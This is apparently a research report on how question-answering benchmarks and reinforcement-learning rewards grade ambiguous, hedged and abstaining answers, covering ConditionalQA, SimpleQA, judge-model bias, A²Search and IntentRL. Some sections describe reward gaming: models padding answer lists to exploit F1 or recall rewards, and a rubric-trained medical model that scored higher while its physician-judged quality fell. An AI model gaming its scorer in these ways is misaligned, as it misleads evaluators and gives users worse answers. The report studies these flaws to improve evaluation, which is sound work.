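A fault in ConditionalQA's official scoring program lets a system score higher by skipping a question than by answering it incorrectly. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks that test whether a system can apply written rules. For ConditionalQA, they copied all 285 reference answers from the development set into a file of predictions, which scored a perfect 1. They then deleted one prediction, and the score stayed at 1. When they replaced the missing prediction with a wrong answer, the score fell to 284/285.

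The program sets the score of a missing prediction to zero, but then averages the scores of only the questions that have predictions. Xiao and Cai rescored the saved responses of three models and included every question in the average.

| Model | Missing predictions | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 58.63 | 58.63 |
| GPT6 Luna | 24 | 52.34 | 47.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 58.02 | 47.23 |

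Gemma had seemed almost level with Haiku, but it came last after the correction. Its predictions were missing because its output was badly formatted, not because it withheld answers. A developer could still exploit the original program by submitting only the questions a system answered with high confidence.

ConditionalQA includes questions that the document doesn't answer, and only an explicit empty list earns full marks on them. The corrected program keeps that rule and gives zero when the prediction is missing.

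Xiao and Cai also found faulty references. One user asks who else may accompany her to a grievance meeting, besides a colleague or a union representative, "if our HR policy allows them to". The supported answers are a family member and a Citizens Advice worker. Neither needs a condition, because the question assumes that HR agrees. But the reference set also includes the colleague and the union representative, and it makes the Citizens Advice worker conditional on HR policy. Under the formula, a correct response scores 2/4 when only the answers are graded and 1/4 when conditions are graded too. Xiao and Cai chose their cases by hand, so they don't estimate how common such errors are.

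### Conditions written in free text

Policy documents contain passages that can serve as conditions, but most ambiguous questions don't come with such passages. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses free-text conditions and defines a condition as a set of constraints that must hold for an answer to be correct. If a user asks who was king of England in 1688, the answer is James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. The benchmark has 200 ambiguous questions from ASQA, each with 20 Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o drafted the conditions, answers and citations from these passages, and human reviewers corrected them.

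Free-text conditions need a judge model, and Li and colleagues use a small GPT-4 model. It gives one score for how well the response's conditions match the reference conditions and another for how well the answers match. As they define the scores, neither depends on which condition goes with which answer. A response that put William III before the Revolution and James II after it could therefore score well on both, unless the judge noticed the swap. Multiplying the two scores for each answer, as ConditionalQA does, would fix this.

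Li and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The condition scores ran from 0.305 to 0.317 out of 1, too close together to rank the models. The answer scores varied more with the instructions than with the model. Here are three of the five:

| Model | No mention of conditions | Model finds conditions first | Reference conditions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
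| Gemma 2 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| GLM4 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Looking for conditions first roughly doubled the answer scores. Li and colleagues say the conditions guided the model's reasoning, which may be right. But a model told to list conditions will also tend to give several answers where it might otherwise give only one, and some of the gain could come from the extra answers alone. The supplied conditions probably also reveal part of the answer, since a model told about the Glorious Revolution has a strong clue to both kings.

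The benchmark can also require conditions that a sensible user would not want. In their discussion of errors, Li and colleagues fault GLM4's response to "Who wrote Hamlet?" for leaving out theories that someone other than Shakespeare wrote the play.

### SimpleQA's rules for doubt words and guesses

Hedges and guesses mostly reflect uncertainty about the facts, and OpenAI's SimpleQA has the best-known rules for grading them. A judge model compares each response with a single reference answer and assigns one of three grades. A *correct* response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An *incorrect* response contradicts the reference answer, even if the contradiction is hedged. A response is *not attempted* if it neither contradicts the reference answer nor gives it in full.

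Expressing doubt does not by itself change an answer's grade. In their instructions for the judge, Wei and colleagues use the names of Barack Obama's daughters as an example. They count "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as correct and "It's possible you may mean Betsy and Olivia" as incorrect. They also count "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as incorrect, because Susan is not one of his daughters.

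The rules are less consistent for partial answers. "Malia" alone is graded incorrect, but "Malia" with an admission of not knowing the other name is graded not attempted. That seems fair, since "Malia" alone implies that Obama has one daughter, but it means that admitting ignorance can change a grade from incorrect to neutral.

Haas and colleagues have since reworded the rules so that a response can mention several candidates as long as it settles on one, which the judge then grades. A response that never settles is graded as not attempted, whereas the original instructions made such a list incorrect. Haas and colleagues wanted judges to treat lists of guesses consistently, so that a model couldn't gain by listing names until one was right.

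The graders in two 2026 papers also differ. The judge in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* accepts any response that "matches, implies or covers" the reference, ignores expressions of doubt and counts even random guesses as attempts. The judge in *Cortex* marks an answer incorrect if it is incomplete or adds a false claim. The table applies all four sets of rules to the same responses. Where the rules don't determine a verdict, it gives the most likely one.

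| Response | OpenAI, 2024 | Google, 2025 | May 2026 rules | October 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect | Incorrect | Probably correct | Incorrect |
| Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie | Incorrect | Not attempted | Probably correct | Probably incorrect |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted | Not attempted | Probably incorrect | Unclear |
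| Which Obama do you mean? | Not attempted | Not attempted | Probably not attempted | Probably not attempted |

The third response could receive any of the three grades. Papers that report "SimpleQA accuracy" may therefore grade guesses differently even when they use the same questions. In the last row, a clarifying question gets the same grade as "I don't know".

### What declining to answer is worth

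The effect of a "not attempted" grade depends on how the evaluator combines the grades. SimpleQA's main score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the correct answers among all questions and the correct answers among attempted ones. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *n* questions not attempted, it simplifies to:

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

Wei and colleagues point out that this formula encourages guessing whenever the model has at least an even chance of being right, but it also encourages less likely guesses. Answering one more question adds 1 to the denominator, whether the answer is right or wrong, and a correct answer adds 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above F/2. A model with an F of 0.40 gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right.

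Suppose a question has two equally likely readings and the reference contains only one. A model that commits to one reading has a 50% chance of matching the reference, which makes guessing worthwhile. If it instead asks which reading the user meant, it gives up that chance of scoring.

Wei and colleagues also suggest a score without this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, an unattempted question earns 0 and an incorrect answer loses *p* points. Guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 50% when *p* is 1 and 90% when *p* is 9. With *p* at 9, committing to one of two equally likely readings earns 0.5 − 4.5 = −4 points on average, so asking is better.

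The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In 2025, Haas and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were about equally reliable when they answered (53.8% and 54.1% correct), but GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Opus 35.5%. GPT-5 had the higher F score, 52.3 to 28.3. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two, GPT-5 would score about −37 per hundred questions and Opus about −13, so Opus would rank higher. A model that declined every question would score zero and rank above both.

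Haas and colleagues label the unattempted share "hedged". Their use of the word is narrower than this report's, because a correct answer that expresses doubt still counts as attempted.

The instructions given to the model also matter. According to its page on SimpleQA Verified, Epoch AI tells models in its version of the test that there is "no penalty for being wrong" and asks for a single best guess. This makes the test a cleaner measure of what a model can recall, but a poor measure of whether it would admit doubt in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models give confident false answers partly because standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

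### How judge models react to doubt

The rules above assume that a judge model can ignore expressions of doubt when told to, but older judges often couldn't. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers that people had marked as correct or incorrect. The judges saw reference answers, so they only had to check whether the content matched.

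| Judge | Correct answers accepted, no added phrase | With a confident phrase | With a doubtful phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

These figures are for 844 correct answers by GPT-4. The smaller judge rejected half of the ones that expressed doubt. On GPT-4's incorrect answers, doubt words raised the judge's accuracy from 46.8% to 87.2%, because they made it reject more answers, whether right or wrong. An evaluator who tested this judge only on incorrect answers would think that doubt words had improved its judgment.

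The larger Llama model was much steadier, and human judges ignored the added phrases. All five judges in the experiment are long out of date, so the figures don't show how far current judges share the bias. A simple check is to grade the same answers with and without doubt words and count how often the verdict changes.

Judging how strong a hedge is takes a different skill from ignoring it. To check whether "probably" and "I'd guess" match a model's real accuracy, an evaluator has to turn the phrases into numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of such phrases from 0 to 100. When asked directly for a rating, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 183, which is a typical error of about 14 points. A small model trained on human ratings had a mean squared error of 51, or about 7 points, and cost almost nothing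 to run.

The comparison probably favours the small model somewhat. Tao and colleagues kept only ratings close to the average for each level of confidence, so the test leaves out many phrases that people interpret differently. The small model also learned from ratings in the same collection, while GPT-5 had to estimate how those raters used the scale.

A judge can give different verdicts on the same response. Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times with the original SimpleQA instructions, using a setting that makes the judge's output more random, and read the responses with the most mixed verdicts. One recurring kind was a "soft refusal". Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show never gives an exact number but implies a very long time. The reference answer is 7. The response could be a false claim about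 the show or a polite way to decline, and the judge's verdicts were split between these two readings. Haas and colleagues added examples of this kind to their instructions but did not report how often the verdicts had varied.

### A verdict for each part

A single grade is too coarse when a response answers one part of a question and hedges on another. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (November 2026) graded each part separately in a small test. Every question had three parts, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is high enough. The model received reference material that covered some of the parts or all three. A judge model then gave each part one of six verdicts.

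| Verdict | Does the material cover the part? | What the response does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answers from the material alone |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answers, but adds an unsupported claim |
| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | Gives no answer |
| Correct withholding | No | Makes no claim |
| Unsupported claim | No | Makes a claim anyway |
| Refusal | Either | Declines on safety or policy grounds |

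The main score is the share of parts, excluding refusals, where the response correctly answers or correctly withholds an answer. Silence, "I don't know" and advice to ask someone else all count as withholding. Any claim made after an admission of doubt is still graded. For example, "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counts as an unsupported claim because the second half goes beyond the material. If the other two parts are right, that response scores 2/3, but it would score 3/3 if it stopped after "I don't know".

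SimpleQA's rules are more lenient here. They class a response as not attempted if it says it cannot name Obama's children but adds that he has two. Mohammadi's rules would count the true statement that he has two children as a claim unless the material mentioned it. This stricter rule makes sense for an assistant that is supposed to rely on supplied documents, since the user may assume every statement comes from them. It would be too strict for a general question, where a correct partial answer is useful.

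Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, both old models, on 30 cases with five attempts each. In a second run, Mohammadi added one sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to say when the material didn't cover a part.

| | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, instructed | Llama, no instruction | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main score | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
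| Unsupported claims, uncovered parts | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Added claims, covered parts | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Unnecessary withholding, covered parts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

One sentence of guidance nearly eliminated the unsupported claims, so the first run mostly measured the models' default behavior, not their capabilities. Llama also began to omit answers it could give, which a test that only counts false claims would miss.

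Many of the remaining errors were missing hedges. The material might say that *most* programmes require a score of 6.5, and the model would reply that the required score *is* 6.5. These cases were hard to grade, both for the judges and for Mohammadi. On a blind sample of 30 parts from the instructed runs, the judge, also Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the human labels on 20. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed on 22.

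Haiku's lead over Llama depended on which model judged the responses. On the same uninstructed responses, the Haiku judge scored Haiku 0.54 and Llama 0.44, while the Sonnet judge scored them 0.30 and 0.32, too close to separate. The Sonnet judge found added claims in 56% of Haiku's covered parts, compared with 25% for the Haiku judge. The Haiku judge may have been lenient in general or favoured its own writing, and Mohammadi notes that the data can't distinguish these explanations. One person wrote the cases and labelled the samples, so the exact figures matter less than the loss of Haiku's lead.

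Some automatic measures are unsuitable for grading hedged answers. RAGAS faithfulness measures the share of a response's statements that the supplied text supports. Mohammadi found that it counts "I don't have that information" as unsupported. In one check, it gave all 20 responses less than a perfect score, including five that a human had judged free of unsupported claims.

The scheme extends easily to ambiguous questions if each reading counts as a part. A response that dates Charles X's reign correctly and admits not knowing who succeeded him would get credit for the first reading. On the second, the admission would count as unnecessary withholding if the material named Louis-Philippe, and as correct withholding if it didn't.

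### Models rarely state their assumptions

Users could easily interpret conditional answers and notes about other readings, but models seldom produce them unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out what the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

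The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the other 471. Only 27 of those answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. The count comes from a search for set phrases, so it may have missed unusual wordings, but the true share is probably still small.

The share of clarifying questions is far above the 5% that Su and Cardie found for AmbigQA. The two kinds of question probably explain much of the difference. "This chief" clearly refers to someone unnamed, while the question about France in 1830 seems complete.

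When the models answered, their error rate rose from 39.1% for complete versions of the questions to 52.0% for incomplete ones. The 52.0% figure overstates how often they got facts wrong, because both versions share one answer key. If the key expects the answer for Geronimo, a model that assumes the chief is Sitting Bull and correctly answers "Lakota" is marked wrong. The figure is a better estimate of how often a user who meant Geronimo would get the wrong answer.

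Doubt words were a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had none, and wrong answers to incomplete questions contained them only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%). Sadi and colleagues also measured how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones and got 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Two human raters initially marked clarifying questions, the models' best behaviour, as incorrect. They agreed on 92.5% of a shared sample, but this did not reveal the mistake because both were making it. A later check moved 247 replies to the "abstained" category, 238 of which were responses to incomplete questions. Those 238 make up all but one of the abstentions on such questions, and the other was a reply that ran out of space. The original labels therefore gave the models almost no credit for asking,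 and would have put the error rate on incomplete questions at about 68% instead of 52%.

### One covering answer under four graders

Suppose a model answers the French question with "Charles X ruled until 2 August 1830, and Louis-Philippe became king on 9 August." The table compares this response with four others. The single-answer grader uses OpenAI's original SimpleQA rules, with Louis-Philippe as the reference answer. The conditional score uses ConditionalQA's scoring method and accepts "the end of the year" as equivalent to "from 9 August". Under the abstention benchmark, a model shouldn't answer the question without more information, so it gets credit only for withholding an answer, as it does on ConditionalQA's unanswerable questions.

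| Response | Single-answer grader | Answer F1 | Conditional score | Abstention benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kings, with dates | Probably incorrect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Louis-Philippe." | Correct | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0 |
| "If you mean the end of the year, Louis-Philippe." | Correct | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Charles X or Louis-Philippe, I'm not sure." | Incorrect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| "Before or after the July Revolution?" | Not attempted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

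The covering answer gets full marks in two columns and probably fails in the other two. A judge might still accept it under the single-answer grader by treating Charles X's dates as harmless extra information. Under the 2025 rules, it might count as not attempted because it doesn't choose one king, but under the May 2026 rules it would probably be accepted because it includes the reference answer.

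Only the conditional score ranks the covering answer above every other response. Answer F1 gives it the same score as the unsure list. But the conditional score gives the bare "Louis-Philippe" zero, which is harsh because a user asking about December wanted that answer. An evaluator could soften this penalty by reporting the score for answers alone next to the score with conditions, as Sun and colleagues do.

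The abstention benchmark scores an answer that covers the plausible readings as zero, the same as a confident guess. That makes sense for a question such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", which has too many possible referents to cover. But the French question has two short answers, and a user who gets both with their dates doesn't need a clarifying question. If a benchmark gives both kinds of question the same label, a model that always asks for clarification will outscore one that asks only when it can't cover the readings.

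## What models learn when coverage is the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored above average. Models tend to learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, because training reinforces a padded answer as much as a correct one if both get the same score.

Rewarding only coverage encourages models to write long lists, and rewarding only precision encourages very short answers. A²Search combines both measures in one formula. IntentRL, Saparina and Lapata's training method for ambiguous requests, rewards recall for some questions and precision for others.

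### A²Search: one formula for every question

Zhang and colleagues built the reward for A²Search on answer F1. Each attempt earns:

- 0 if its format is invalid, for example because the model never searched
- 0.1 if the format is valid but no answer matches the reference set
- 1 − α × (1 − answer F1) if at least one answer matches

The constant α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much reward an imperfect answer loses. Repeating an answer in different words doesn't raise the reward, because each reference answer counts as at most one hit and every repeat lowers precision. The table gives the reward for four responses to the question of who ruled France in 1830.

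| Response | Answer F1 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Charles X | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Both kings and eight other monarchs | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Napoleon | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with each of the three values of α. At 0.8, the model ended up giving close to one answer per question, and at 0.2, its lists of answers kept getting longer. They chose 0.4 because it led to a moderate number of answers.

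They attribute the long lists to the fact that, with α at 0.2, any response with one correct answer earns at least 0.8, however many wrong answers surround it. But the padded list still earns less than "Charles X" alone in every column. Padding helps because it reduces the chance that every answer is wrong. Suppose a question has one reference answer and the model's best guess has a 50% chance of being right. Adding a second guess lowers the reward if the first was right and raises it if the second was. The second guess raises the expected reward if its chance of being right exceeds 21% when α is 0.8, 9% when α is 0.4, and 4% when α is 0.2.

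The training method strengthens this effect. It compares the 16 attempts at a question with their average and divides by their spread, so only relative differences matter. If all 16 attempts contain a correct answer, α cancels out. α therefore affects training only on questions where some attempts contain no correct answer, and these are the questions where the model is least sure of the facts. As a result, α controls how freely the model guesses as well as how many readings it covers.

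### What A²Search learned

The main results compare A²Search with two models of the same size and a larger one. Each model gave one response per question, scored by answer F1 with exact matching.

| Model | Four multi-step benchmarks, average | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|
| A²Search, 7B | 48.4 | 48.1 |
| Same questions, original reference answers only, 7B | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| Trained on AmbigQA, 7B | 31.1 | 47.5 |
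| ReSearch, 32B | 46.2 | 44.1 |

The second row is the most informative comparison because the training questions are the same. The extra answers that the data pipeline found and the reward that lets the model use them together added about four points. ReSearch, a search model more than four times the size of A²Search, catches up when given three attempts, averaging 48.8. A judge model also scored A²Search above ReSearch, 62.7 to 60.7, so exact matching doesn't explain the lead.

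On the AmbigQA benchmark, A²Search narrowly beat even the model trained on AmbigQA. A²Search was not trained on AmbigQA's annotations, but its training data included 15,000 questions from AmbigQA's source, Natural Questions.

The number of answers A²Search gives is better evidence of whether it learned to cover readings than its gain on the multi-step benchmarks. Those benchmarks have one reference answer per question, so a second valid answer lowers precision, and a second guess helps only if it happens to match. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model learned to cover readings. A²Search averaged 1.51 answers per question and gave a single answer 75% of the time. It gave several answers to 47% of the questions on MuSiQue, where Zhang and colleagues' pipeline had found alternative answers for 19.7%, and to 15% on TriviaQA, where the pipeline had found them for 7.0%. Across the seven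 benchmarks they checked this way, the model gave several answers about twice as often as the pipeline found alternatives.

The model seems to respond to ambiguity, since the two shares rise and fall together. The pipeline's strict vote probably explains some of the twofold gap, and guessing some of the rest. On AmbigQA, where people had searched for the readings, the error is in the opposite direction. About half the questions have several reference answers, but the model gave several answers to only 23%.

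### IntentRL: recall or precision, depending on the question

Saparina and Lapata trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to list up to five readings, each with its answer. If a training question has several reference answers, the reward is recall, so that the model looks for every reading. If it has only one, the reward is precision, so that the model doesn't invent others. Both rewards use one-to-one matching. The reward doesn't depend on how the model words its readings, so the training data needs only the answers.

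Recall gives half marks for answering one of two readings and doesn't penalize extra answers, so only the five-answer maximum limits padding in responses to ambiguous questions. On a question with one reference answer, the correct answer scores 1 alone and 0.5 with one extra answer.

The model must choose how many answers to give without being told which reward applies. Assume that every ambiguous question has two readings and that the model can answer both. If it couldn't tell ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, giving two answers would earn more on average than giving one whenever over half the training questions were ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata repeated ambiguous questions until they outnumbered the others three to one. With that mix, always giving two answers earns 0.88 on average and always giving one earns 0.63.

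### Results on Abg-CoQA

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built the conversational test, Abg-CoQA, from CoQA, a collection of conversations about short passages. Abg-CoQA contains 8,615 questions, 994 of them ambiguous. In one example, a conversation about Meryl Streep's role in *Out of Africa* leads to the question "What did she do?" "She" could mean Streep, who acted in theatre, film and television, or her character, who tried to run a coffee plantation and had an affair. Unclear references like this made up 49% of a sample of 50 ambiguous questions. The rest were unclear about the time (23%), the kind of answer wanted (16%) or the event (12%).

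Few CoQA questions are ambiguous in their original setting. Guo and colleagues therefore picked questions that a model answered correctly with the full conversation but not with a shortened one, and showed annotators only the last one or two exchanges. Restoring the earlier exchanges would remove some of the ambiguity, so a model trained on this data may learn to list readings that an assistant with the whole conversation could rule out.

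The labels are also uncertain. Two annotators who judged the same 68 questions agreed only modestly on which were ambiguous (Cohen's kappa of 0.26). Still, clarification made people's answers more alike. Word overlap between answers averaged 65.3% on a sample of ambiguous questions and 75.2% on the test questions once a clarifying reply had specified the reading.

IntentRL's score of 72.9 on Abg-CoQA's standard word-overlap measure is not directly comparable to the human score of 75.2. IntentRL could offer five answers and have the best match counted for each reading. The people were told which reading to answer and gave one answer.

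Saparina and Lapata therefore also used a judge model to measure recall, precision and full coverage. All four rows below start from the same small Qwen3 model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reference answers. The last row shows IntentRL trained without repeating the ambiguous questions.

| Method | Recall, ambiguous | Full coverage, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Precision, unambiguous |
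|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 62.3% | 45.5% | 42.7% | 40.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.1% | 20.3% | 70.3% | 70.6% |
| IntentRL | 78.1% | 61.0% | 53.5% | 40.7% |
| IntentRL, original mix of questions | 45.8% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 82.1% |

IntentRL covered by far the most readings, but its precision on unambiguous questions was no better than the untrained model's. That precision and its 90.9% recall on the same questions imply that it gave more than two answers, on average, to questions with one reference answer. Doubtful labels could account for some of this, since another annotator might have accepted the extra reading. They can't account for the 30-point gap between IntentRL and supervised fine-tuning, which used the same labels.

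The last row fits the calculation about the mix of questions. Only 11% of the original training questions are ambiguous, and the model trained on them almost always gave one answer. Saparina and Lapata similarly explain that easy unambiguous questions give a strong and steady reward, while ambiguous ones are rare and hard. When they reached the three-to-one ratio by discarding unambiguous questions rather than by repetition, full coverage was almost the same, at 59.4%. The ratio matters much more than the number of examples, and a developer can use it to choose between a model that lists too many answers and one that commits to a single answer.

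### Results on database queries

Extra answers were far less of a problem for IntentRL on Ambrosia, a benchmark of ambiguous database requests. Its full coverage was 74.1%, compared with 58.8% for supervised fine-tuning, and the two methods had the same precision on unambiguous questions (74.7%). Saparina and Lapata give two likely reasons. The untrained model was already less prone to over-listing here than on Abg-CoQA, and the reward was more reliable because it compared query results instead of words.

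The mix of questions mattered here too. Without the repetition, full coverage on Ambrosia fell to 9.2%.

Ambrosia's training and test questions are similar, so AmbiQT, another set of ambiguous database questions, is a harder test of what the model learned. Without any training on AmbiQT, IntentRL reached 49.1% full coverage and supervised fine-tuning reached 9.1%. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, given only instructions, reached 38.2%. On Ambrosia, IntentRL led the same Qwen3 model by 74.1% to 18.3%. Much of IntentRL's advantage on Ambrosia therefore comes from practice on that kind of question, but a useful part of it carries over to AmbiQT.

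Training also taught the model to give readings that repeated sampling missed. Saparina and Lapata asked the untrained model each Ambrosia question ten times, with no mention of ambiguity, and pooled the answers. Full coverage was zero because the model kept giving the same reading.

### Do the stated readings fit the answers?

The reward doesn't depend on the wording of the readings, so a model could give correct answers with meaningless readings. Saparina and Lapata checked for this with 30 ambiguous questions from each dataset. Three annotators judged whether the reading in each pair supported or explained the answer.

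| | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged | 80 | 92 |
| Judgments that the reading fits | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Pairs on which all three annotators agreed | 81.0% | 84.0% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Kappa is low here mainly because nearly every judgment was positive. Two people who each approve nine pairs in ten at random will agree 82% of the time, and the Abg-CoQA annotators agreed about 87% of the time, only slightly above chance. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to this problem, was 0.84 and 0.87. The low kappa still matters because it means the annotators often disagreed about which pairs were bad.

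Annotators also checked only whether the reading in each pair explained the answer. They approved pairs that met this test even when the answer was wrong, and they did not judge whether anyone would plausibly mean that reading.

One published output shows how a response can score well and still be hard to use. Given a request for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget, IntentRL listed five readings, each with a description and a query. Two queries apply the budget only to thrillers because they leave out the brackets, and two others apply it to both genres, so the response should earn full coverage. But none of the descriptions mentions a thriller-only budget, and a user who wanted that result would have to spot the missing brackets. The fifth query looks for films that are both horror and thriller, but as written it can never return a row.

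### Are surplus readings the safer mistake?

Saparina and Lapata defend IntentRL's low precision by arguing that, in safety-critical applications, giving too many plausible readings is better than silently committing to one that may be wrong. The argument has some force, since a user who gets one confident answer has no sign that another reading exists.

The first assumption is that the extra answers are plausible, and sometimes they are. When asked which other state had ruled Silesia besides Bohemia, IntentRL gave five answers, while the reference set had three. The two extras, the Piast duchy and the Austrian Habsburg Monarchy, both come from the passage, and a user would lose little by reading them. The database example is less reassuring because its extras are near-duplicates and a query that finds nothing. Saparina and Lapata also found readings as vague as "The question is ambiguous",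 sometimes with the answer "Unknown". A precision of 40.7% doesn't show how many of the extras are harmless and how many are false.

The second assumption is that users have time to read the list and will pick the right entry. The Abg-CoQA results allow a rough estimate of how much extra reading this involves. In a thousand questions with the test set's mix, about 117 would be ambiguous. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, IntentRL would answer every reading of nearly 50 more ambiguous questions and include the correct answer to almost 120 more unambiguous ones. But users would also have to read about a thousand extra answers to the unambiguous questions. That could be worthwhile if an unnoticed mistake means a wrong dose of medicine, and may not be if it means a wrong film title. Saparina and Lapata ran no user study, so nobody knows how often people would pick the right entry.

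Medical advice provides a partial test of rewarding coverage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to satisfy rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. The reward adds up the requirements an answer meets, much as recall adds up the readings it covers. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, training raised the smaller model's rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral was clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long, and in one case the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters. A judge model, not clinicians, scored the answers on both sets of criteria.

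Length was apparently not the main cause of the lower score, because cutting the answers by 42% did not restore it. The reward let the model make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. Grouping the same items and giving credit only when an answer satisfied every item in a group recovered about a third of the loss. Average recall has the same weakness when one reading is dangerous to miss, since covering an easy, harmless reading earns as much. Rewarding only answers that cover every reading would stop the model from making up for a missed reading with an easier one, although a small model might then succeed too rarely to learn.

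Adding precision to the reward also helps, and it need not reduce coverage. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted a sentence towards precision only if it was both correct and necessary for some item on the rubric. Each item's one unit of credit was split among the sentences that addressed it, so repetition added little. They combined precision and rubric coverage in a weighted F1 score. The resulting answers were 2.6 times shorter than those trained on coverage alone and covered about as much of the rubric. On HealthBench, a judge model rated the coverage-trained model's answers above the untrained model's only 22.1% of the time, but this rose to 74.1% with precision in the reward. IntentRL's reward for ambiguous questions has no precision term, so adding one is an obvious thing to try.

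Fixing the length of the list is a simpler way to prevent padding. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give exactly three different diagnoses for each patient, and rewarded it based on how many were correct. A version of the method also attaches a confidence to each answer, such as 0.40 for tuberculosis and 0.30 for pneumonia, so a hurried reader can see which to consider first. But the model gives three answers even when one would do, so readers can't use the length of the list to judge ambiguity.

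The first answer in a list can also become less reliable. The model trained to give three diagnoses averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses per patient, while three separate attempts by a model trained to give one averaged 0.62. But its first diagnosis was correct only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. The single-answer model also dropped to 42% when Puri and colleagues asked it for three diagnoses at once, so the loss seems to come from asking for a list rather than from the new reward. On programming tasks, however, the first answer became more accurate, rising from 29% to 49%.

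## When covering every reading beats committing to one

The choice of measure can determine whether covering every reading beats committing to one. Suppose a question has two readings and a model correctly answers only one of them. Its answer F1 is 0.67, its single coverage is 100% and its full coverage is 0. Adding a second answer can't improve its single coverage, but would raise its full coverage if correct and leave it at 0 if wrong.

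When a response correctly answers one of a question's two readings, its Answer F1 is 0.67. A correct second answer raises the score to 1, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.50. The possible gain is twice the possible loss, so adding a second answer raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. As with SimpleQA's F score, the break-even chance is half the response's current score. With four readings and one correct answer, F1 is 0.40, so the next guess needs only a 20% chance. Answer F1 therefore rewards the least likely guesses on the questions with the most readings, where the list of answers is already hardest to read.

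An extra answer to an unambiguous question cuts F1 from 1 to 0.67, and a correct second answer to a question with two readings raises it from 0.67 to 1. A model that can't tell ambiguous questions from clear ones should therefore give two answers only if ambiguity is more likely than not, as under IntentRL's reward. AmbigQA is close to this break-even point, since about half of its questions have several answers. In Abg-CoQA, a conversational dataset, only about 12% of the test questions are ambiguous. A model that always gave two answers there would average 0.71 even if it never missed a reading, while one that always gave a single correct answer would average 0.96.

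These calculations ignore the user's time and give rare readings the same weight as common ones. Some graders also reject lists outright. To decide which response serves a user best, an evaluator has to specify how much a longer answer or an extra question should count against a response.

### Putting a price on words and questions

Berant and colleagues do this with a simple formula:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (number of words in the assistant's final answer)

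Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, measures the word overlap between the answer the user finally gets and the correct answer for the reading they had in mind. A clarifying question lowers the score by α points, and each word lowers it by β points. β should be high for a voice device, and α should be high for a user who doesn't want an extra exchange.

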